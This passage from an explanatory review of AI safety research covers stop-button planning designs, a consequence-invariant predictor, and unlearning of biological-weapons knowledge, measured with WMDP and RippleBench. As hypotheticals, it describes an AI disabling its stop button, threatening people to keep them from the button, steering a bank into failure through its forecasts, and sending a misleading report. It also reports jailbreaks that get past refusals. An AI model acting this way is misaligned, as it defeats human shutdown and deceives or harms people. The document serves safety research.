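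The rule also works only if the diagram marks people as agents. If it represents a person as a mass of cells, with no single part that counts as an agent, there is nothing to cut. One commenter imagined the AI reasoning that it could never influence an agent, but had found some inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" that produced useful results. That idea stands in for the missing influence, much as the unnamed variable replaced the flood in the basement. Shimi and Hubinger hope that an AI might learn to mark agents cautiously by copying humans, who tend to see agents everywhere. Holtman thought that even imperfect marking would prevent some manipulation.

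### Planning in a deliberately wrong world

Holtman sees LCDT as one case of a more general method, counterfactual planning, which uses two separate models. The first, the learning world, describes the AI as it really is, collecting observations and using them to learn how its surroundings behave. The second, the planning world, reuses what the AI has learned but contains a deliberate error. The AI finds the best action in the planning world and carries it out in the real world.

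A simple version plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, although the AI will keep running after that. Another, Holtman's, plans as if a stop button had no effect. Suppose an AI can earn 1 a day for 100 days, but people will press the button after day 10. It could spend one day disabling the button. With an accurate planning model, it expects to earn 10 if it leaves the button alone and 99 if it disables it. With Holtman's model, it expects 100 if it leaves the button alone and 99 if it disables it, so it leaves the button alone and people can still use it to stop the AI.

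In Holtman's design, only the agent in the planning world maximises the reward, and the button never stops that agent. The real AI just carries out whatever action the planning calculation selects. A critic might say that a sufficiently intelligent AI would realise that the button stands in the way of its goal, but Holtman replies that this confuses the planning world with the real one.

This planning world is also more believable than the one with the burnt kite. It differs from reality only in the software that runs the AI, and somebody could easily build an AI without a stop mechanism. The learned model of people and objects can stay as it is. So a planning model can be deliberately wrong without being incoherent, and how strange it becomes depends on what the developer changes.

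But leaving the AI's model of people unchanged has a drawback. Holtman describes an AI that wants paperclips and considers threatening to kill everyone who does not help make them. The people in the planning world react as real people would, so the AI may predict that the threat will work better if it first keeps them away from the button. The edit removed the AI's direct reason to control the button but not this indirect one. LCDT would rule out the threat because it works only by changing people's decisions, but it would also rule out a polite request.

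Both designs assume that the AI has a separate planning stage where a developer can make the edit. They also need the learned model to be accurate about the real world. Otherwise, an action that looks harmless in the planning world could accidentally damage the stop mechanism.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, a non-profit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes instead to build an AI that doesn't choose its answers for their effects. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe an AI that only gives probabilities for statements. It can predict how people plan and deceive, and what its own answers will lead to, but its training never rewards it for the effects of those answers. They call such training consequence-invariant.

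Suppose a bank will fail with probability 0.2 if the published forecast is below 50%, but a higher forecast starts a panic that raises the probability to 0.99. Forecasts of 20% and 99% are then both accurate. Forecasts are often scored by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. The average error is 0.16 for the 20% forecast and about 0.01 for the 99% forecast. If training rewarded the predictor for the accuracy of its published forecasts, it could learn to ruin the bank by publishing the 99% forecast, because the outcome would then be easier to predict.

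LawZero's predictor would train on a fixed set of data, so the results of its forecasts could not affect that training. Developers could add those results to the data for a later predictor, as ordinary observations. But they could not keep whichever version had done best after release, since that would select a predictor for the effects of its forecasts.

The predictor would still learn that its forecasts have effects. It treats publishing a forecast as an intervention, an action that can change later events but tells it nothing new about earlier ones. A forecast q for the bank is consistent if

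q = Q(failure | do(publish q)),

where Q is the predictor's probability and "do" marks the intervention. Both 0.2 and 0.99 satisfy this equation. The predictor does not choose between them. That is the job of the scaffold, ordinary program code around the predictor, which has to follow explicit rules that people can audit. It could, for example, publish the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm.

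The training data also separates facts from what people say. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the data records that the website made the claim, and the predictor has to infer whether the claim is true. Likewise, when a text expresses someone's wish or goal, the predictor should treat it as evidence about that person rather than imitate it, as an ordinary language model might.

### Can training be indifferent to consequences?

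Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical test for whether training is consequence-invariant. Swapping the labels of two futures that were equally probable at the start should leave the training process exactly the same, because nothing in the training favours one future over the other.

In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line, and the predictor's published probability of a step to the right becomes the true probability, as long as it lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor could steer the marker without ever being wrong. Let b(z) be the forecast at position z minus 1/2, so that a positive value pushes the marker right. If the predictor treats left and right alike, then

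b(−z) = −b(z).

To steer the marker to +5 from anywhere, the predictor would have to push it right at both −3 and +3, which would violate the equation. But pushing the marker towards 0 from both sides satisfies the equation, so the test rules out only some kinds of steering. The test also applies to the training process, and a partly trained predictor may still make lopsided errors.

The main safety result groups predictors by the size of such errors, meaning how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the bound would be one in a million.

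Nobody can calculate either number directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm occurs only if it approves 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% probability and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

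This is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. Errors in neural networks often have a common cause, as with the 28 shared neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. A single fault in how the predictor recognises psychological harm could cause thousands of wrong answers, so R might be much larger than in the illustration.

The argument for a small C is more convincing, because training that ignores consequences does not directly select for dangerous predictors, though it could still do so by accident. The proposal remains theoretical, and the process that would label the training data exists only as a list of requirements.

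### Keeping the knowledge and removing one use

All three designs let the AI learn how it affects people, but they handle that knowledge differently, as the case of the misleading report shows.

| Design | Chance of approval the AI would predict if asked | What happens when something has to choose a report |
|---|---|---|
| LCDT | 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the report | The AI assumes 0.58 for both |
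| Holtman's planner with a stop button | 0.5 or 0.9 | The AI uses 0.5 and 0.9, and ignores only the button |
| LawZero's predictor | 0.5 or 0.9 | The scaffold decides what to do with the two figures |

LCDT protects the manager by making the AI ignore its correct prediction that its report will influence the manager. This also makes the AI ignore the effects of honest explanations. Holtman's planner would send the misleading report, because the edit made to it doesn't concern managers. A developer could add another edit that does, but would have to foresee each similar misuse of the AI's knowledge.

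LawZero's predictor needs no false assumption. Like the predictor with fixed cameras, it can understand a possibility without acting on it. But if a developer wrote a scaffold that sent whichever report was more likely to win approval, the scaffold would send the misleading one. Bengio and colleagues would add a guardrail that uses the predictor to estimate how much each output raises the risk of a specified harm, and withholds the output if the increase is too large. The guardrail would stop the report only if the developers had counted misleading a manager as a harm. The complete system can therefore still deceive people, although people could read the code that made it do so.

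These designs are also hard to apply to existing language models. LCDT needs a diagram that marks the agents, and a language model does not come with one. LawZero's predictor would not start from an existing language model because such a model has already learned to imitate people, including their goals.

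## Removing knowledge of biological weapons from a language model

LCDT, Holtman's planner and LawZero's predictor all leave the AI's knowledge in place and restrict how the AI uses it. Developers have tried the blunter approach of removing dangerous knowledge from ordinary language models. The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people can often get past refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat them. A jailbreak could not extract instructions for making a pathogen from a model that lacked that knowledge.

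### A test of dangerous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that researchers still use to measure how well such knowledge has been removed from a model. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are about biology, 1,987 about computer attacks and 408 about chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

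The questions are a proxy for real weapons questions, because a public list of those would help attackers. They cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, lies close to it or forms one part of it. They are harder than a general biology course but easier than instructions for making a weapon. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

The researchers left out 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, then used them to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Zephyr-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. A low score on the public questions therefore suggests that a model lacks the more dangerous knowledge too. A model that scores high may still not be dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts it knows into a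 working plan.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published the test together with an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU never trains on the test questions. For biology, its forget set is the scientific papers that the question writers drew on, and its retain set is ordinary text from Wikipedia.

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. RMU changes these internal states at one layer, as follows:

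1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, and pick a fairly early layer (the seventh, for Zephyr-7B).
2. Choose a random direction u and keep it fixed throughout.
3. Run the model on forget text and measure how far its internal states are from c·u, a point some distance c along the random direction. The average squared distance is the forget loss.
4. Run both models on retain text and measure how far the new model's internal states have moved from the frozen copy's. The average squared distance is the retain loss.
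5. Adjust the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce the total loss, then repeat with more text.

The total loss is

L = L_forget + α · L_retain,

where α sets how strongly the method protects the retain text. Suppose an internal state had only two numbers instead of thousands. If c·u is (3, 4) and the state for some forget text is (1, 2), that text adds 2² + 2² = 8 to the loss. If the state for some retain text drifts from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), the squared distance is only 0.01. But the researchers set α to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, so this tiny drift adds 12. RMU therefore has to find changes that move the forget text a long way and leave the retain text almost exactly where it was.

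The later layers were trained on internal states of a normal size, and the researchers' experiments suggest that they cannot use the enlarged ones. The direction in which the states are pushed hardly matters. An earlier version of the method, which pushed them towards those of a novice in the subject, worked because it made them larger, and a random direction worked just as well.

RMU disrupts how the model processes text that resembles the forget set, rather than locating and deleting facts about pathogens. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it alters only three layers.

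### What the models lost

The researchers used RMU on three models to remove knowledge of biological and computer attacks together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
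| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Two of the models fell to about the level of guessing in introductory virology, which the researchers had wanted them to keep. The average over all 57 MMLU subjects fell by no more than two points, so almost none of this damage was visible in it. Scores in college biology held up fairly well. Dangerous biology was therefore linked closely enough to virology that removing one badly damaged the other, but it was not linked that closely to biology as a whole.

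The choice of retain set probably contributed. It was general Wikipedia text, which did little to protect virology. Li and colleagues had also collected ordinary biology papers to use as a retain set, but RMU did better without them, because a retain set too close to the forget set can teach the model what it is supposed to lose. If the two kinds of text produce similar internal states, RMU cannot easily change the states for one without changing them for the other.

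The damage to neighbouring subjects varied. When the researchers made Zephyr-7B unlearn law, its law score fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, and its score on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Unlearning economics lowered the economics score from 60.2% to 27.3%, but the econometrics score only fell from 45.6% to 41.2%. Physics would be a better test of whether removing a subject also removes an inference pattern, because it relies on mathematics. Unlearning physics lowered the mathematics score from 34.6% to 29.2%, a loss of more than half of the model's margin over guessing. But Zephyr-7B could barely do the mathematics beforehand, so this is weak evidence.

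Li and colleagues then tested whether any of the knowledge had survived. They trained probes to read the right answers from the altered models' internal states, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated jailbreak against Yi-34B, using one prompt about biology and one about computer attacks. The jailbreak broke the original model's refusals within 50 steps, but the altered model still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps.

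Further training was more effective. When the researchers fine-tuned an altered model on the forget set for computer attacks, its score on that subject recovered. But the forget set could have taught the knowledge again, so the recovery does not show that the knowledge had survived. Barez and colleagues describe recoveries after training on harmless, unrelated text, which are much better evidence that knowledge was only suppressed.

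### Measuring damage at a distance

MMLU has only one virology section, so it cannot show where the damage around a removed subject stops. RippleBench can show this because it tests a model on topics at many distances in meaning from the target. Rinberg and colleagues define the ripple effect at each distance as the average accuracy lost there. If a model answered 75% of questions at distance 10 correctly before unlearning and 60% afterwards, the ripple effect there would be 15 points. RippleEdits, an earlier test of edited facts, followed stated relations such as "sibling". Because RippleBench uses closeness in meaning instead, it can connect flu vaccines with COVID vaccines, although facts about one do not follow from facts about the other.

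The researchers built the questions from Wikipedia with the help of a language model, Claude Sonnet 4:

1. The language model named the main topic of each WMDP biology question, such as the anthrax bacterium. This gave 584 seed topics.
2. A search system ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in meaning to each seed topic. An article's rank is its distance.
3. The language model extracted five to ten facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them.

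The result was 352,961 different questions on 70,706 topics. For the influenza B virus, the ten highest-ranked articles include other flu viruses. Those ranked between 50 and 100 include the rhinovirus, which causes colds. Those between 250 and 500 include general articles on subjects like DNA sequencing, and those beyond 500 are mostly unrelated, such as lists of films.

Ranks are only a rough measure of distance. Wikipedia has so many articles about influenza that the 400th-closest may still be closely related, while the 50th-closest article for a rarer subject may have little to do with it. Names with several meanings can also distort the ranking. The closest article to the one on the herbicide Agent Orange is about an album by that name.

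Rinberg and colleagues paid crowd workers to check the ranking. Each worker saw a topic and chose which of two others was more closely related to it. When one of the two was among the ten nearest and the other was far away, the workers agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time. When both were far away, the workers did no better than chance. So the difference between rank 5 and rank 500 is meaningful, but the difference between rank 200 and rank 600 may not be.

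Workers also answered some of the easier biology questions. They got 76% right with the extracted facts and 48% right without them, so the facts contained the answers. Neither figure changed much with distance, so badly written questions probably did not produce the shape of the curves. Workers also matched 85% of article excerpts and 96% of WMDP questions to the right topic, where guessing would have scored 25%. Since few crowd workers know much specialised biology, the researchers repeated all of this with 100 school-level topics, such as photosynthesis and World War II.

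Some of the apparent damage to distant topics may be damage to nearby topics counted again. The same article can be near one seed topic and far from another, and the researchers count it at both distances. Each question appears at almost eight distances on average. But the unlearning targeted all of the seed topics together, so an article that is 600th from anthrax and fifth from influenza is close to the target. Suppose a fifth of the articles at distance 600 were like this and lost 20 points each, while the rest lost nothing. The curve would show a loss of 4 points at distance 600, even though no article far from every seed topic had lost any.

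Second, the right answer is C for 44% of the questions and A for only 10%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this does not affect the comparison, because both models answer the same questions. Their argument holds only if unlearning does not change how often a model picks each letter when it doesn't know the answer. A model that had lost all its knowledge would score 44% if it always chose C and 10% if it always chose A.

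### Eight methods

The researchers applied RippleBench to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using versions that earlier researchers had altered with eight unlearning methods.

| Method | How it alters the model |
|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Makes its predictions worse on forget text and better on retain text |
| RMU | Pushes internal states on forget text in a random direction |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | Does the same while simulated attacks disturb the internal states |
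| Representation noising (RepNoise) | Makes internal states on harmful text resemble random noise |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | Makes it write about the target as a novice would |
| Representation rerouting | Turns internal states on the target towards unrelated directions |
| PullBack & proJect | Removes the directions in its internal states that go with the target |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | Trains it against simulated attempts to restore the knowledge |

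Gradient difference combines the backwards training described earlier with ordinary training on the retain set. It doesn't clearly specify what the model should do instead of predicting the forget text. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues designed ELM to specify this in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024). The model estimates how likely each next token would be if an expert on the target were writing, and how likely if a novice were. Training then lowers the probability of tokens that the expert is more likely to write than the novice. At the basic setting, a token with a probability of 0.2 that is four times as likely from the expert as from the novice drops to 0.05, before the method rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

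### What the ripple curves look like

Every method reduced accuracy most on the topics nearest the target. The losses were generally smaller further away, though some remained beyond distance 50. Gradient difference and TAR did the most harm, reducing accuracy on the nearest topics by more than 25% and causing large losses at all distances, even on articles with no connection to biology. ELM's losses shrank smoothly with distance. Representation rerouting and PullBack & proJect barely affected distant topics, but they also reduced accuracy less on the nearest ones.

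This pattern held throughout training. Rinberg and colleagues tested each method at eight stages and compared its effects at distances 1, 50 and 500. Methods that made the model forget more near the target also tended to do more damage far away. Accuracy kept falling under RMU, but under ELM it dropped sharply near the target and then partly recovered. With gradient difference, some middle stages did better than later ones. A developer could therefore get a different curve from the same method by stopping training at a different point.

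*PreUnlearn* (2026) also found that damage fades with distance from the forget set, and that its size depends on the method. In an earlier, smaller version of RippleBench, Rinberg and colleagues instead reported sharp breaks, with forgetting that depended more on whether a topic came from WMDP than on its distance from the target. In both accounts, damage is worst near the target, but it remains unclear whether it declines steadily or drops off at a boundary.

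To see whether the curve depends on the method or the model, the researchers also tested ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B. The ripple curves were nearly identical to the one for Llama. This is good evidence that ELM's curve depends on the method, although Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, so the four models are not fully independent. The researchers tested RMU only on Llama and Zephyr-7B, and the other six methods only on Llama.

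RMU's general side effects can vary widely between models. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to remove the same kinds of knowledge, Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 57.5%, while the score of a version of Llama-3-8B not trained as an assistant fell from 62.1% to 40.1%. The settings a developer chooses for each model may account for much of this difference. The height of a curve can depend on the model and how carefully the method is tuned for it, even though the method may determine the curve's shape.

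### The bomb next door

The altered models that lost harmless knowledge also kept much of what the developers wanted to remove. They scored much worse on the WMDP questions than on new questions about the nearest topics, a difference Rinberg and colleagues call the bomb-next-door gap. For example, a model might fail a WMDP question about a pathogen but correctly answer another question about the same pathogen or a close relative.

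They suggest that the methods suppress particular forms of words without changing the underlying concepts. Some of the gap could also come from articles that rank close to the target but have nothing to do with it, which may happen because a word like "mole" means one thing in chemistry and another in zoology. The gap is smaller when they measure distance by similarity in meaning instead of by rank, because ranks exaggerate small differences between the closest articles.

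The gap has other possible explanations. WMDP questions come from specialist papers that are also in RMU's forget set, while RippleBench questions come from Wikipedia, so a model could lose the specialist details and still know what an encyclopedia covers. A general account of anthrax is much less useful to an attacker than those details. The distribution of correct answer letters also matters, because a model that always chose C would score 44% on RippleBench and might score only about 25% on WMDP. The gap does show that a low WMDP score is not enough to conclude that a model has lost the subject, but it is harder to tell how much dangerous knowledge remains.

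Such a model can suffer from both collateral damage and surface suppression. Opponents of blocking also predict that a block will both cripple the system and fail, but they expect it to fail because the system rebuilds what it lost. These models had no chance to do that, because nobody trained them further before the test. If they could still answer questions about the target, the method most likely never reached that knowledge.

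*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a mechanism that could produce both problems. Methods like RMU train a model to associate words from the forget set with disrupted internal states. Those words then act as triggers, so a harmless question that contains one can get a wrong or meaningless answer. For example, a nurse who asks how to store a vaccine could get nonsense because the question names a virus. By the same logic, a dangerous question that avoids the trigger words might get a correct answer.

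### Forced and incidental damage

The nurse's problem is incidental damage, which a method that recognised its target better would avoid. Other damage is unavoidable because a useful ability depends on the same harmless facts as the dangerous one, and removing the dangerous ability completely means removing some of those facts.

A ripple curve mixes losses that follow from logical dependence with incidental ones, because topics that depend on each other are often close in meaning and often appear in the same texts. The far end of the curve, which includes topics such as lists of films, is easier to interpret. No fact in a list of films is a premise for making a pathogen, so any real loss there must be incidental. Gradient difference and TAR probably caused a good deal of incidental loss, even allowing for articles that the test counts at several distances.

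Comparing methods is another way to separate unavoidable damage from incidental damage. If one method removes more of the target than another and does less harm elsewhere, then removing the target did not require the other method's extra harm. Gandikota and colleagues report these scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Version of the model | WMDP biology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.3% | 63.7% |
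| RepNoise | 59.9% | 60.1% |
| RMU | 46.2% | 56.5% |
| ELM | 32.2% | 61.6% |

RMU lowered the model's MMLU score by 7.2 points. ELM lowered it by only 2.1, while bringing the score on dangerous knowledge much closer to guessing, so at least five of the points lost with RMU look avoidable. ELM's inventors ran this comparison and may have tuned their own method more carefully than its rivals. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), from other researchers, presents a newer method that lowers WMDP scores further than RMU on two small models and keeps slightly more of the MMLU score.

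This reasoning sets an upper limit on the damage that removal must cause only if the better method really removed the target knowledge. ELM may have merely suppressed answers to familiar questions, and the bomb-next-door gap makes that a serious possibility. Removing what remains might damage more of the model's knowledge of virology, so the small losses from today's methods do not prove that complete removal would do little damage.

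Removing other kinds of knowledge also causes incidental losses. *PrivUn* (2026) studied the unlearning of personal information and found that losses spread between pieces of information that shared internal structure in the model, rather than along social networks or other explicit links.

Some of this spread is useful. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* reports that models made to unlearn some harmful knowledge also lost harmful knowledge that was not in the forget set. Instructions for theft do not contain instructions for a bomb, so removing one does not seem to require removing the other. A developer who eliminated all incidental spread would lose this benefit and would need a forget set that covered every danger separately.

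Better removal methods cannot prevent damage when the targeted knowledge is also useful. WMDP includes 228 questions about viral vectors, which are viruses that researchers alter to carry genes into cells. Gene therapy depends on these vectors, but knowledge of them could also help someone misuse a virus, so Li and colleagues counted it as part of the target. A model that loses this knowledge will be less helpful to people who develop gene therapies.

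The researchers left chemistry alone because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability. They also thought biology better suited to unlearning than computer security, where defenders need most of what attackers know. A model can lose the history of biological weapons programmes without becoming much worse at helping to develop treatments. For knowledge with important beneficial and harmful uses, they suggest that developers give the public the altered model and let approved users, such as virologists, work with the original.

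## Removing a hundred ordinary topics, and the losses that standard tests miss

The ripple curves for dangerous biology all concern one target, so they cannot show whether some subjects are harder to remove cleanly than others. *PreUnlearn* describes a broader experiment with ordinary Wikipedia text, in which the researchers also tried to predict the damage before removing anything.

The researchers sorted passages into ten clusters of similar meaning and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster. They then used three methods to remove each set from Llama-3.1-8B and from Qwen2.5-7B, another open language model, starting from a fresh copy each time. This produced 600 altered models. They tested each one on its own forget set, on other passages from the same cluster, and on passages from the other nine clusters. The 100 forget sets cover only ten subjects, so they are less varied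 than sets on 100 different subjects would be.

### Three ways to remove a text

Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set. Ordinary training reduces a model's prediction loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token. Gradient ascent increases this loss, which has no upper limit. The loss rises by 2.3 each time p falls tenfold, whether from 0.1 to 0.01 or from 0.01 to 0.001. The method therefore keeps changing the model long after the model has forgotten the text.

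Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, worked with a model that knew the biographies of 200 fictional authors. When they used gradient ascent to remove some of the biographies, the model's score on everything else soon fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish.

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), multiplies each gradient-ascent step by a weight

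w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β),

where r is the text's current probability divided by its original probability, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and the step is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, w has fallen to about 0.02 by the time the text is a hundred times less probable than before. The pressure on the model fades as it forgets. Combined with training on a retain set, NPO gave reasonable results even when the researchers removed half of the authors, whereas earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

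UNDIAL, the third method, gives training a fixed end point. A language model assigns a score to every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. UNDIAL subtracts a set amount from the score of the token that the model should forget, leaves the other scores alone, and trains the model to match the resulting probabilities. For example, subtracting 3 from the score of a token with a 90% probability gives a target of 31%. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that long training with gradient ascent or NPO wrecked a model, though NPO took longer, while a model trained with UNDIAL settled at its target.

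### How far the damage spread

*PreUnlearn* measures damage mainly by how many times higher a model's perplexity is after the removal. For Llama-3.1-8B under gradient ascent, the researchers also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages and counted how many more the model got wrong afterward.

| Text | Perplexity after, divided by perplexity before | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
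|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 5.20 | 9.3 |
| Same subject | 3.80 | 3.6 |
| Other subjects | 2.42 | 2.9 |

A perplexity of 10 would rise to about 24 even in subjects that nobody had tried to remove. The order in the table was the same for both models and all three methods, but the size of the effect varied. Gradient ascent multiplied Qwen's perplexity on its forget sets by 12.85. NPO and UNDIAL multiplied that perplexity by only 1.05 to 1.65 in either model, and did less harm elsewhere.

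Those two methods did less harm partly because they removed less. Even gradient ascent left most of the target in place. Llama's accuracy on questions about the forget sets fell only from 61.4% to 52.1%. Continuing until it could no longer answer those questions would probably have done much more damage to its knowledge of the other subjects.

To compare removals of different strength, *PreUnlearn* defines a collateral damage ratio:

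ρ = ln(perplexity after / perplexity before, on other text) / ln(perplexity after / perplexity before, on the forget set).

The logarithm of perplexity is the model's average prediction loss per token, so ρ is the extra loss on other text divided by the extra loss on the target. A ratio of 0 means the removal didn't change the loss on other text. A ratio of 1 means it raised the loss equally on both, and a ratio above 1 means it raised the loss more on other text than on the target.

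For Llama under gradient ascent, the averages in the table give ln 3.80 / ln 5.20 ≈ 0.81 for the same subject and ln 2.42 / ln 5.20 ≈ 0.54 for other subjects. By this measure, gradient ascent was barely selective. If NPO multiplied perplexity by 1.65 on the target and 1.31 on other subjects, its ratio for other subjects would also be about 0.54, so a method can have small side effects without being precise.

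The accuracy figures look better. The loss in other subjects was about 0.31 of the loss on the target (2.9 / 9.3), and the loss in the same subject was 0.39 of it. Much of the rise in perplexity evidently did not reduce the number of correct answers. The losses on passages in the same subject and in unrelated subjects also differed little, although these figures come from only one model and one method.

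### Predicting the damage

A developer would like to know which removals are risky before carrying them out. *PreUnlearn* trained three kinds of statistical model to predict ρ from 80 measurements of each pair of a forget set and a set of other text. These included the length of the passages, the variety of their vocabulary and how close the two sets were in meaning. None of the measurements came from a model that had already undergone unlearning.

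They tested the predictors by predicting the results for each of nine subjects from the other eight, and kept the tenth subject for a final test. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ρ that the best of the three predictors accounted for. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Model and method | Each of nine subjects | Tenth subject |
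|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.89 |

These results are good, but they somewhat overstate how well the predictors would work in practice, because a developer would not know in advance which of the three to trust. For Qwen under gradient ascent, the predictor that did best on the nine subjects, with a score of 0.87, scored only 0.50 on the tenth.

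The researchers recommend their predictions mainly for ranking forget sets by risk, and here their figures conflict. For UNDIAL, they give a rank correlation between predicted and actual damage of 0.86 to 0.90 in one place and 0.59 in another, apparently for the same kind of test. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions put every case in the right order.)

Distance in meaning between the two sets was the strongest predictor of damage, and removal did less damage when the sets were further apart. Removing a forget set did more damage if its passages were long or very similar to one another. The researchers measured distance with a small separate language model, without looking inside Llama or Qwen, so the damage seems to depend on the content of the texts and not just the quirks of one network.

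### Entangled knowledge or a blunt method?

If facts depend on one another, that would explain why damage fades with distance from the removed topic. But gradient ascent has no term that protects other knowledge, so it could also produce this pattern by changing whatever the texts have in common. Training another model from scratch without the forget set, and checking whether it has the same gaps, would help distinguish the two explanations.

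Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, made this comparison with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. They took a network that sorted pictures into 100 classes and retrained it without half of its couch pictures. The retrained network recognised 99.7% of the remaining couches. When they instead applied gradient ascent to the original network, it recognised only 66.6% of them. Its accuracy on all the remaining pictures was only 1.3 points below the retrained network's, so the overall score barely reflected the 33-point loss on couches.

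Retraining preserved recognition of the other couches, so the network could have forgotten the deleted ones without losing the others. Gradient ascent was also less effective than retraining at making the network forget the deleted pictures. After gradient ascent, the network still recognised 68.6% of them, while the retrained network, which had never seen them, recognised 47.4%.

Dolgova and Stich also proved that gradient ascent produces this pattern in linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. When it removes one example, the extra error on another is roughly proportional to the square of their overlap in the model's features. If features have a standard length, the extra error is nine times as large at an overlap of 0.9 as at 0.3 (0.81 / 0.09 = 9). The damage therefore fades with distance, even though retraining would have avoided it. A curve like the one in *PreUnlearn* is not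 enough to show that the lost knowledge depended on the target.

Other experiments on language models also suggest that much of the damage is avoidable. Peleg and colleagues made Llama-3.2-3B forget the 1986 *Challenger* disaster with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set. With an older set of training questions, the model's average score on facts it should have kept fell from 51.1% to 23.8%. Accuracy fell from 36% to 6% on questions that merely had the same form as those about the disaster, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, and from 70% to 42% on questions that shared a word with them, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep ocean trench.

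The researchers then trained with a broader set of examples that included questions like these. The model now scored 45.2% on facts it should have kept, and it revealed fewer of the target facts than before. The broader set avoided about 21 of the 27 points of damage without any change to the method.

Facts about the shuttle *Challenger* other than its loss were harder to protect. With the older training questions, accuracy on these facts fell from 44% to 16% or less under all six methods the researchers tried. These facts may really be entangled with the facts about the loss, but the drop could also come from another gap in the older questions.

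Some of the damage may come from trying to remove things the model never knew. *Confess What You Know* (2026) describes gradient ascent on a mixture of text a model had memorised and text it had never seen. The unseen text caused most of the damage to retained knowledge. With no specific memory to remove, gradient ascent changed features that the retained text also used. The *PreUnlearn* researchers chose Wikipedia because language models have usually read it, but Llama got almost 39% of the questions about the forget sets wrong before any unlearning, so it probably never knew some of what they tried to remove.

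A more selective method can leave the shared features alone. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found directions in a model's internal states that many different texts have in common and removed them from each update. If an update were (3, 4) and the first number stood for a common direction, only (0, 4) would remain. They report that using this method to remove dangerous facts about biology and computer attacks from Llama-3.1-8B did 30 times less damage to general performance than the best competing method. It also kept the model's accuracy on those facts much lower after attempts to restore them.

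Sondej (2026) argues in *RepSelect* that unlearning is damaging and easy to undo because it changes shared features, which further training soon repairs. On this account, knowledge is entangled in that different facts share some internal features, but the facts also have features of their own, which a careful method can target. The damage in *PreUnlearn* is therefore better evidence about gradient ascent than about the least damage that removal must cause.

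### Searching for lost knowledge

All of these tests begin with a list of questions, so they can miss losses that nobody thought to ask about. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for such losses in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They define a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well and the altered model answers badly, even though the forget set does not contain the answer.

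The researchers made questions in two ways. For neighbouring knowledge, they had a language model pick keywords from the forget set and write harmless questions about them, without using the altered models. For example, if a forget text said to mix two chemicals to make a bomb, a question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking.

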